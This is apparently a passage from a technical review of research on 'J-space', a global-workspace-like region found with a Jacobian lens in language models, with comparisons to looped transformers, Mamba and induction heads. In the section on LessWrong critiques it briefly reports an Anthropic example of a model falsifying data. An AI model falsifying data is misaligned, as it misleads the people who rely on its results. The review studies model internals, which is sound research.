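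It's harder to say what the damaged tasks have in common. Anthropic's public summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve J-space, but the ablation also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Part of the damage may come from making specific words harder to produce, although the researchers spared the words the model was about to say. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need J-space. The experiments with Spanish and with line lengths avoid this problem because they compare tasks that depend on the same information.

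### Capacity and competition

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much J-space contains at one time by rebuilding activations from more and more J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, after about 25 vectors, adding another J-lens vector helped no more than adding a random one. Together, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random vectors explained.

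Several vectors can stand for one idea, so the researchers also had the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed about six of the words the model had already read, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, it soon showed nearly all 80 words on the list, including those the model hadn't reached yet. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens's output within a few words.

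They interpret this as a workspace that can hold one coherent topic but few unrelated items. But the result for animals could be explained more simply if the lens only displays words the model might soon write, because a list of animals is likely to continue with other animals.

Another experiment gives better evidence of competition. The model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on something else. When it was told to think about citrus fruits, "orange" was at the top of the lens partway through the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" was at the top, then "seven" at later layers. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a similar case: "bridge" and "California" appeared while Claude copied a sentence and thought about the Golden Gate Bridge.

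The researchers then gave the model two such tasks at once. When both tasks involved concepts, whether one concept was present at a token made little difference to whether the other was. A concept and a calculation rarely shared a token. Where one was present, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. The calculated answer also appeared less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This looks like a real but mild limit, because the model could usually do the two tasks in different parts of the sentence.

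These instructions also show that the task affects what enters J-space. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. The instruction hardly changed the output of a probe for Python code whose J-space component had been removed, although real Python code changed it a great deal. The instruction therefore added something to J-space without altering how the model represented the code elsewhere.

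### The middle layers and an ambiguous country

The lens gives meaningful readings from about 38% of the way through the network. Before that, they are mostly noise, and from about 92% they switch to the next word the model will write. The researchers don't know whether J-space is empty in the early layers. The average Jacobian, which links each layer to the end of the network, may be a poor approximation over such a distance.

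They therefore looked for a change around layer 38 with a measurement that doesn't use the lens. In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace suddenly, in an event that neuroscientists call ignition. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness produces either a strong, widespread response or a weak one, with little in between. To imitate this, the researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and supplied a mixture of two countries as the next token:

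(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries. At each layer, the researchers measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

In early layers, the activation followed the mixture, so 40% of A in the input put it roughly 40% of the way to A. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as α increased. Even when the mixture was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

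The abrupt switch isn't specific to J-space, however, because the rest of the activation also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply. This suggests that the whole network resolves the ambiguity around the layer where J-space becomes useful. It doesn't show that signals compete for a limited workspace that one enters and another doesn't.

### What is functional and what is architectural

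Gurnee and colleagues claim that J-space has many of the functional properties of a global workspace and only some of its architectural ones. By architecture they mean the way the theory says the brain is organised. Some of that could develop through learning, so their division differs from the one between a network's design and its weights. The four conditions fare differently on each side of that second division:

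| Condition | What the transformer's design provides | What the experiments found in trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | heads and MLPs without fixed specialities | no evidence of clearly separate modules outside J-space |
| Bottleneck | no narrow channel | about 25 active J-lens vectors, with a small share of the variance |
| Broadcast | later layers can read whatever earlier ones add | one swap can change the answers to different questions |
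| Selection | attention that depends on the current contents | the task changes what enters, by an unknown mechanism |

The weights also provide some evidence of broadcast. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads specialise in passing J-space contents between positions. Butlin et al. urge caution about this kind of evidence. The lens selects directions that have large effects on later output, so it isn't surprising if they also have large effects inside the network.

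Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic commentators. They are impressed that a division between a workspace and other processing appeared during training, even though the architecture has no such division and the training objective doesn't require one. They suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for using information flexibly, one that brains and artificial networks reach independently.

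The experiments support the claim that the workspace is learned. A network with random weights couldn't distinguish Spanish from French, so the swaps must depend on learned computation. The workspace is also present before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But Gurnee and colleagues don't know when it first appears, and finding it in related models from one company is limited evidence that it is a universal solution. The transformer's design may also have made the workspace easy to learn, since the layers share a stream and training therefore favors a format that later layers can read.

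Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between J-space and the brain's workspace. In their version of the theory, the brain's workspace has its own type of neuron, while J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain can also keep a thought active through loops, though they think a transformer's depth and the text it writes may partly compensate for not having them. Their suggestions led to new tests, including one in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. Preliminary results suggest that ablating J-space harms prediction of the last word when other words come in between, but not when the two words are adjacent.

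### A working memory or a workspace?

Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives a rough view of it. He leaves open whether this memory is like a global workspace, and he considers the workspace claim the least interesting in the paper.

He explains the memory without assuming a workspace. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the text shows which of them will be needed. Many athletes' names could lead to "basketball", and many later circuits might use it, so it is efficient for the model to represent the concept in one consistent direction, much as programmers use a common format so that separate programs can exchange data. A consistent direction would explain the France and China swaps even if nothing competed for space.

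Nanda and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens made from only 25 prompts. They found similar but less distinct bands of layers. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and attempts to get it to hold a concept in mind were moderately successful. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked well, but the arithmetic test failed.

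The most problematic result is for two-step questions. Swapping the hidden concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. In Claude, the earlier effect of the hidden concept was the main evidence that the swap doesn't simply carry part of the answer with it. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. He also says the failures may reflect his team's mistakes or a weaker model, so they don't count strongly against the results for Claude.

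Some commenters on LessWrong are more sceptical. One suggests that the lens partly shows a buffer of words the model may soon need to write. This fits the list of animals and one of Anthropic's examples, in which a model was falsifying data. The lens at first showed words such as "realistic" and "improved" that could plausibly come next. The suggestion doesn't fit the line-length experiment as well, because the number affected the answer in a task where the model had to write only a letter.

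Another commenter argues that Gurnee and colleagues found a good way to identify useful directions, but no separate channel for accessible information. On this view, ablation may distinguish tasks whose intermediate steps happen to match single words from tasks whose steps don't. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* accepts that the method is useful but doubts that it has revealed a space. A limited workspace could be a shared format within the same stream, so the lack of a separate channel doesn't rule one out. The point about single words is a good one, and better lenses for longer phrases would help to test it. The Anthropic team has built such a lens and used it to swap concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven".

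Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long offer the most useful way to describe what is at stake. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- A privileged set: the model can report some of its representations and use them flexibly.
- A privileged stream: these representations also form a unified whole, for example because they share a mechanism that controls what enters.
- A full workspace: the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them, as the theory describes.

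They find the evidence for a privileged set strong, and the swaps and the Spanish passages support that judgement. They see encouraging signs of a stream, such as hidden steps that lead to further steps, but aren't fully convinced. The representations for arithmetic and for creative writing might be accessible for unrelated reasons and have little influence on each other. They don't object to the term "global workspace", but they note that the paper offers no evidence of separate modules. Without such modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

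The competition between a concept and a calculation is some evidence for a stream, because it suggests that different contents use a common resource. Stronger evidence would come from finding the mechanism that lets a representation into J-space and showing that this mechanism responds to what J-space already contains. Gurnee and colleagues have not yet identified it.

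## The workspace tests on other designs

Gurnee and colleagues studied standard transformers from one company, so their results can't fully separate what the design contributes from what training contributes. Within a few months of the J-space paper, researchers had tried two ways of separating them. One was to change the design and look for the same function, and the other was to keep the design and change the training.

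### Looped transformers

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a way to assess AI systems for consciousness, points out that the J-space result concerns a single pass through a network and doesn't establish recurrence, which the brain uses to keep a thought active. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether a stack of layers can serve the same function as recurrence.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the J-lens analysis and eleven kinds of experiment on two looped language models, with a standard transformer for comparison.

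| Model | Layers | Layer applications per pass | Predictions that training scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 48, all applied 4 times | 192 | one after every loop |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, then 4 applied 16 times, then 2 | 68 | only the final one |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64, each applied once | 64 | only the final one |

Wang and Reid used the equivalence behind the unfolding argument and treated every application of a layer as a layer of its own, a method they call virtual unrolling. For Ouro, the number of a virtual layer is

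v = 48·s + l

where s is the number of loops already completed and l is the layer. Layer 30 is virtual layer 30 in the first loop and virtual layer 174 in the fourth. Ordinary recording software keeps only the last activation that a layer produces, so Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that saves each one separately. They could then calculate the Jacobians with the original code.

In Ouro, a single lens aimed at the end of the network showed only punctuation during the first three loops, whereas lenses aimed at the end of each loop gave sensible words. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", these lenses showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second loop onwards. This fits the finding in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) that looped blocks tend to go through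 the same stages as an ordinary transformer, once per loop.

Although "Italy" is readable in both the second and the third loop, Ouro doesn't simply carry the same vector from one to the other. When Wang and Reid applied the average Jacobian between the two loops to the earlier activation, they could not recover "Italy" from the result, though the same kind of map carried "Italy" across 39 layers of Qwen. Their explanation is that training scores Ouro's prediction after every loop, so each loop converts its conclusions into something close to output words, and the next loop has to encode them again.

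In Huginn, an answer such as "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third repetition and stayed readable through all 16. Huginn apparently keeps recomputing the answer rather than storing it. It receives an encoding of the prompt at every repetition, and Wang and Reid replaced that encoding partway through with the encoding of a different prompt. The final answer changed to suit the new prompt in all 30 tests, including those with about a quarter of the repetitions left. When they cut the encoding off instead, the answer soon became unreadable through the lens.

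These differences affect where an edit works. Swapping one concept for another, such as France for China, changed Qwen's answer to match in 42% of trials. The rate for Ouro reached 38%, but only when Wang and Reid made the swap in all of the last three loops; it was 21% when they made the swap in the second loop alone. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of the second loop and 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place, evidently because the later loops recomputed it from the prompt.

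Ablation gave a similar result. Removing one concept's direction from Ouro's second loop left all 42 answers correct, because the later loops restored it. Removing ten directions there left only 6 correct.

Wang and Reid tested two kinds of report in three models: Huginn, Ouro and Qwen. In the first test, they took a word that the model was about to say and swapped it for another of the same kind. Huginn did best, with the new word entering the top five in 98% of trials. In the second, they injected a concept that the model had not been computing and asked the model to name it. Ouro named the concept in 31% of trials and Qwen never did. In Huginn, none of the 97 injected concepts reached the top 100.

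Wang and Reid suggest that a model learns to name injected concepts only if its predictions are scored after every loop during training, but three models are too few to establish this. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compares eight looped models and groups them by whether they receive the prompt once, as Ouro does, or again at every loop, as Huginn does. The internal vectors settled for 98–100% of tokens in the models that receive the prompt at every loop, but only in some cases in the others. Either feature, or something else in the training, could explain the difference between Ouro and Huginn.

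Wang and Reid conclude that both looped models, Ouro and Huginn, have a workspace, but their results support the more limited claim that a network can reuse weights and still learn concepts that it can report and use in later steps. Swapping the hidden concept in a two-step question worked in 52% of trials with Qwen, 29% with Ouro and 6% with Huginn, though Huginn answered only 28% of these questions correctly before any edit. The switch between two countries was also much more gradual in Ouro, and Huginn showed no sudden switch.

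A version of Ouro trained further on reasoning gave mostly similar results, but it switched between countries more sharply than the original. It also lost a sign of selectivity. In a small test, the original model's lens showed a passage's language more often when the question depended on it, but the retrained model's lens showed it equally often either way. These properties therefore depend partly on training, even when the design stays the same.

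### Mamba's recurrent state

The J-lens can find useful directions in systems that nobody would expect to have a workspace. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours a direction v according to the product

a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the output. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across contexts. A direction with an average effect of 2 and consistencies of 0.9 across positions and 0.5 across contexts scores 0.9. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the lens responds to these factors in a Bayes filter, a procedure that updates probabilities as evidence arrives.

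They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variance in the activations. The small share that Gurnee and colleagues measured for J-space is therefore weak evidence of a narrow channel. In a new design, the swaps and ablations matter more than the lens readings.

Mamba differs more from the transformer than Ouro or Huginn does. It has a residual stream, but it moves information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the recurrent state in several Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

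Wang and Reid then looked for known intermediate concepts in six kinds of task and scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked those concepts. In Mamba-2, the state lens did better than the stream lens on all six. It scored 0.80 on the order of operations in arithmetic, compared with 0.46 for the stream lens, and 0.56 on multi-step questions, compared with 0.48. Combining the two lenses raised the score on multi-step questions to 0.68. When they scrambled the entries of the state before applying the state lens, its score on those questions fell to 0.02.

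One prompt was a question about what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle. The concept "Seattle" appeared in both lenses at the word "Needle". In the stream, it dropped out of the top 100 while the model processed "its northern border" and returned at the end, but at one layer of the recurrent state it ranked first throughout. Other concepts behaved differently. For example, in a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" appeared in the stream but never reached the top 100 in the state.

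Redirecting answers was much harder than reading concepts. Swapping the hidden concept in both the stream and the state produced the matching answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 two-step questions, depending on the Mamba model. But the count was just 5 for Pythia-2.8B, a standard transformer of similar size, and none of these models answered more than 27 of the original questions correctly. The weak results may reflect the limited ability of small models more than anything about Mamba. Wang and Reid warn that the models also differ in training data, size and vocabulary, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

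The type of edit matters as well. Let a and b be unit vectors for the original concept and the new one. An ordinary swap can move the activation away from b if the activation already extends further along b than along a. Wang and Reid tried an edit that always pushes towards b:

x_new = x + |x · a| (b − a)

When Mamba-2 had to name a member of a category, this brought the new word into the top five in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the ordinary swap. But on two-step questions, the models often gave the new concept itself as the answer. If the edit replaced Einstein with Newton and the question was about the person's first name, a model might answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right new answer on 16 of 90 questions, while editing the state and the stream together produced it on none.

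Removing up to ten lens directions from the state at each point in Mamba-2's middle layers left all 37 initially correct answers correct. The state clearly contains readable concepts, but this result gives no evidence that the model depends on them there, since it could have used the copies in the stream.

Mamba-3 also complicates the explanation of why Ouro could name injected concepts. Mamba-3 named 49 of the 101 concepts that Wang and Reid injected into its recurrent state, although it has no loops over its layers and therefore no per-loop predictions to score. Mamba-1 named none of 99. Scoring every loop therefore isn't necessary for a model to name injected concepts, at least when they are injected into a recurrent state.

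### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, presents evidence that Mamba may lack a workspace. The study measures how suddenly information appears as one moves up through a network's layers. Rahbar trained a linear probe at each layer to do language tasks such as recognising grammatical sentences, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy:

accuracy(l) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(l − l₀)))

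The curve rises from "low" to "high" around layer l₀, and a larger β makes the rise steeper. The average β, which Rahbar calls the Ignition Index, was 130.0 for nine standard transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models. Rahbar considers Mamba's more gradual rise consistent with a lack of global broadcasting, because Mamba has no attention. With random task labels, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real information about language.

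The probes read only the residual stream, so they would miss any shared information that Mamba keeps in its recurrent state. This might reconcile the index with Wang and Reid's findings, but it is an inference that neither study tests. Huginn's index was 111.0 when Rahbar followed it by depth and 234.8 when he followed it by repetition, which makes it more plausible that the choice of where to measure matters.

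But probing the state would probably not make Mamba look more sudden. Wang and Reid repeated the test that gradually changes one country into another, and measured how much of the range of mixtures the switch took up. It took up 0.98 of the range in Mamba-1's state and 0.92 in Mamba-2's, but only 0.30 and 0.23 in their streams, compared with 0.41 in the stream of Pythia, a standard transformer. On this measure, the state switches very gradually, and both Mamba streams switch more sharply than Pythia's. The two tests may disagree because this one changes the input and the other compares layers.

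The index also has problems. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy makes most of its rise within 4.39/β layers, which is less than a tenth of a layer for either average. These averages mix nearly vertical curves, whose β Rahbar capped at 300, with much flatter ones. The gap remains without the capped curves, at 77.2 against 36.4, but the models overlap. The smaller Mamba model scored 111.5, above GPT-2 Small at 104.7. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B scored 175.7 in the main results, but a separate analysis with fewer sentences gave the model a score close to zero late in training.

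Mamba's lack of attention may not prevent it from broadcasting. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) shows that one can rewrite a Mamba layer as a form of attention, in which each output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens and the weights depend on the text. Later layers in Mamba can also read what earlier layers add to the residual stream, as they can in a transformer. The Ignition Index may have found a real difference between the designs, but it provides little evidence that Mamba can't broadcast.

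### Networks with a workspace built in

Some engineers build a workspace into the design instead of looking for one that training produced. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a shared space that would translate information between separate networks, such as one for images and one for language. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) replaced direct messages between modules with a workspace of limited capacity. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, researchers added an explicit workspace to pretrained language models in 2026.

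We know from such a design that modules can exchange information through the workspace, but not what the trained modules do with it. He and Wu developed a test to find out. Suppose one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first might send the holder's name, which the second looks up in its own memory. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is the kind of use global workspace theory describes. But if the first module has access to both kinds of fact, it might work out the place itself and send the answer for the second to pass on, which they call relay. Cutting the connection would ruin the answer in both cases.

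To tell them apart, He and Wu take a message from one run and put it into another. In the first run, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second run, Bill has the football, and he is in the kitchen. They put the first module's message from the second run into the first run, and leave the second module's memory alone:

| What the second module does | Predicted answer |
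|---|---|
| ignores the message | room |
| relays the answer in the message | kitchen |
| looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital |

If Bill had been in the hospital in both runs, relay and recombination would both have predicted "hospital", so the test could not have distinguished them. Many ordinary patching experiments have this weakness. He and Wu first checked their test on four small networks, each designed so that it had to relay or had to recombine, and the test identified the right procedure in all 4,096 cases.

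Their main model has four modules. One reads only facts about who holds what, another reads only facts about where people are, and the other two have no memory. In each of four rounds, the modules produce messages that compete for a place in the workspace, and every module receives the resulting mixture:

broadcast = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + π₃m₃ + π₄m₄

The m's are the messages, and the network learns how to set the weights π, which can also favour sending nothing. He and Wu trained four copies, scoring only the final answers. In 97.2% of 2,048 cases, the transplanted message produced the answer that recombination predicts. Without the transplant, the models gave that answer in 0.4% of cases.

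The message acts like a search term for the second module's memory. When He and Wu kept the transplanted message but restored the queries the second module had originally sent to its memory, the original output returned in all but one case. When they kept the original message and swapped in only the queries that the transplanted message had produced, the transplant's effect appeared in all but one case.

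In this design, neither module can answer the question alone, so the wiring strongly encourages recombination. Another model had similar parts but allowed one module to read every fact, and its output could read the workspace directly. Two trained copies answered every question. Every module received the broadcast, but replacing it with one from another run changed none of 2,048 outputs, because the module that could read every fact had done both steps itself. Since this model's wiring and task also differ from those of the main model, the comparison doesn't show that training alone made the difference.

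In a closer comparison, He and Wu trained two models with the same design and starting weights, in which the first module could read both kinds of fact. One model trained on consistent facts. For the other, they randomly changed the second module's facts about the answer in every training question that needed both kinds of fact, so only the first module could work out the right answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 test questions right and did badly without the workspace. An ordinary patch from a second run in which only the first module's facts differed had the same effect on both models.

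In the football test, the model trained on the altered facts relayed in 511 of 512 cases, and the other model recombined in all 512. Changing the facts in only a quarter of those training questions was enough to make four more models relay in most cases. The architecture is the same and the procedure differs, so the difference lies in the learned computation. A component labelled "workspace" in a diagram may hold information that other modules combine with their own, a finished answer, or something that no other module uses.

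The main model has only 6.9 million parameters, and its worlds contain four objects, four people and four places. It continued to recombine in worlds twice that size without further training, but the tasks are still simple lookups with known answers. He and Wu also knew every route between the modules, and researchers don't have that knowledge of a large language model.

Ablation is less reliable when modules can also exchange information outside the workspace. In two models whose modules had a second connection, switching off the workspace made only 22 of 512 answers wrong in one and 6 in the other, although transplanted messages still changed some outputs as recombination predicts. A similar extra route might explain why ablating Mamba-2's state had so little effect.

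He and Wu ran one test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first named the owner of an object, then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the internal representation of another name raised the number of answers that fit recombination from 12 to 71 out of 128. They knew where the message was because the model had just written the name. To run the same test on J-space, they would first have to find which parts of the model read from it and what information those parts already have.

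## Attention as selection and routing

In a standard transformer, only attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. A name early in a prompt can affect a much later word only if some head copies information about it forward. Each head does this by computing a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. The word "attention" suggests more than that, because a person who attends to one voice at a party largely stops hearing the others.

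### Where a head reads and what it copies

A head working at position i gives a score to that position and to every earlier one:

s(i,j) = (W_Q · x_i) · (W_K · x_j)

Here x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The product W_Q · x_i is the query, W_K · x_j is the key, and the score is high when the two point in similar directions. Most models also divide the score by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

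A(i,j) = e^s(i,j) / Σ_k e^s(i,k), with k ≤ i

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The head then mixes information from the three positions in these proportions.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head therefore does two separable jobs. The query and key weights determine where it reads from, and the value and output weights, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies from there. A researcher can run a model once, record the attention shares, and run it again with those shares frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs, the tokens' contributions to the prediction then add together.

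This split causes errors that no setting of a head's weights can avoid. For example, a head in a one-layer model might make "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". In both cases it reads from "keep", and what it copies doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of real one-layer models. Other parts of a model can compensate for them.

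The architecture gives each head a possible route from every position to every later one, which makes 4,950 routes in a text of 100 tokens. Training sets how queries match keys, and the prompt determines which positions match. The attention formula doesn't imply the narrow limits of human attention. Positions compete for shares of a single head's attention, but GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which can all read from different positions, and a head with nothing useful to copy must still distribute all of its attention.

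### The induction head

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. When a trained language model reads "Mrs" again, it tends to predict "D", the first token of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the attention heads that produce this behaviour by completing the pattern A B … A with B. These heads also complete the pattern in sequences of random tokens, so they can't be relying on memorised word pairs.

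In small models, the mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "D" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the latest "Mrs", a head in the later layer produces a query that matches this information. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head therefore gives most of its share to "D", copies it, and makes "D" more likely as the next token.

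The earlier head changes the keys that the induction head compares with its query. In a one-layer model, the key at "D" depends only on that token and its position, so it doesn't indicate that "D" followed "Mrs".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that no choice of weights lets a one-layer transformer solve this task unless it is very large. In one version of the task, the input is k pairs of symbols followed by a question mark. The first symbol of each pair is 0, except in one pair, where it is a question mark. The second symbol is either 0 or 1. The correct output is the digit that follows the earlier question mark.

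Alice knows all the digits, and Bob knows where the question mark is. Attention adds up contributions from separate positions, so Alice can total the contributions of her digits without knowing which one Bob needs. She sends him the totals, and he adds his own part and finishes the network's computation. If the network always works, Bob can recover whichever digit he needs from this one message, so the message must contain at least k bits. Its length is proportional to the number of heads h, the vector length m and the bits of precision p. For a text of length n, this gives

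h · m · p ≥ c · n

where c is a constant. Doubling the length of the text doubles the size that a one-layer network needs. A two-layer network can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and doubling the text adds only a constant number of bits to its precision. The proof allows any processing of each position before and after attention, so an MLP wouldn't help. It also needs no unproved assumption, unlike the argument that transformers of fixed depth can't track shuffled cups.

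According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a similar argument shows that small one-layer transformers can't check whether brackets match in long texts. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result by proving that two layers are enough for induction heads that match the last several tokens, not just the last one.

### An abrupt change in training

A two-layer transformer with random weights has the architecture needed for induction heads, but the heads form only during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction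 heads appeared. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning stayed weak.

The new ability made the models much better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again.

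One-layer models might differ from deeper ones in other ways, so Olsson and colleagues changed the design to remove the particular obstacle. They let each head blend the key at one position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = a · key at j + (1 − a) · key at j−1

The model learns a value for a between 0 and 1 during training. The key at "D" can now contain information about "Mrs" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the missing route, rather than some other effect of having one layer, had held the one-layer models back.

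However, the route doesn't determine what a model does at a particular stage of training. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes small transformers that learned to predict sequences in which each token depends on the one before. They began by treating all tokens as equally likely, then predicted whichever tokens were common in the sequence so far, and then switched rapidly to using what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The paper also gives evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. The architecture was the same at every stage, so we can't tell from it which procedure a given checkpoint uses.

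### From attention weights to interventions

Attention shares are easy to display, but researchers have disagreed about whether the words with the largest shares explain a model's decisions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In recurrent text classifiers with an attention layer, they could often find very different shares that left the prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative shares separately for each input, whereas a real model must produce all its shares from one set of weights. They proposed stricter tests, including a comparison with a model that attends equally to every word.

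A transformer's attention head computes how much to read from each position separately from what to copy, so the shares alone don't determine how much each position contributes. If a head gives a share of 0.9 to a position from which it extracts a vector of length 0.1, that position contributes a vector of length 0.09. A position with a share of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5. In later layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, so a large share there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

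Researchers now mostly rely on interventions such as patching and ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They didn't ablate their largest models, where the evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Both might result from something more general, such as the model learning to use its layers in combination.

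An intervention can also test a single route by which a head affects the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) tested whether first-layer heads contribute to the answer directly or only by preparing information for the second layer. Removing their direct effect on the output, while giving the second layer its normal input, reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. The direct route had helped earlier in training, so the heads' role changed even though their position in the network was fixed.

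### Heads that carry J-space content

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a search for heads that specialise in moving the contents of J-space from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on two properties of its value and output weights:

- Gain is how strongly the head passes on J-lens vectors compared with random directions.
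- Label preservation is how well the copy keeps its identity. If the head's output for "spider" is closer to the "spider" vector than to any other J-lens vector, it scores 1. If it is only the fourth closest, it scores 1/4. The researchers averaged these scores over the vectors and compared the result with the same measure on random directions.

The researchers called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads". As a control, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them, and selected the best heads for the rotated set in the same way. Those heads scored much lower on both properties, so the weights favour the actual J-lens directions.

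The researchers then ablated the broadcast heads. In the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words in the lens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's first choice of next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But when the researchers injected a concept into the model and asked whether it noticed one, ablating the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads didn't reduce it.

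Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long say this is the kind of evidence they would want for a unified stream of accessible information, but they find it inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head would average 0.5 if every J-lens vector came out second closest, or if it copied half of the vectors perfectly and scrambled the rest. The broadcast heads might each carry only a fragment of J-space, or carry all of it imprecisely. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that copy most of J-space accurately.

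The scores also leave out the query and key weights, so they measure what a head would copy if it read from a position, but not whether it reads from that position in a particular text. The ablations partly make up for this by showing that the heads matter in actual use, but they don't show which head carries which concept.

### Selecting from an image

Global workspace theory also requires the system's current task to influence what enters the workspace. Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang tested this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a connector translates these into vectors the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question.

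*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* used 100 photographs, chose three objects in each, and asked a model one question about each object without naming it. It used a version of the J-lens to compare how highly the three objects' names ranked just before the model answered. A photograph counted as a success at a given layer only if the right object's name ranked highest of the three for all three questions.

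In Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as a workspace. It rose much less when the image was plain grey, so the wording of the questions doesn't account for most of the effect. Huang and Wang found a similar pattern in nine models from three families, though some models differed in how reliably the question selected the right object even when their lenses showed the answer equally well.

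The lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, so part of this result may reflect the model preparing its answer. One example is harder to explain that way. An image showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. A question about the object on the left made both "cup" and "blue" more readable, and a question about the other object did the same for "book" and "yellow", though neither question asked about colour.

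Huang and Wang also tested whether the model uses this content. They showed it a flag and asked for the country's capital, then replaced the part of its activations related to that country with the part for another country. When they used five lens directions per country, nearly every answer changed to the other country's capital.

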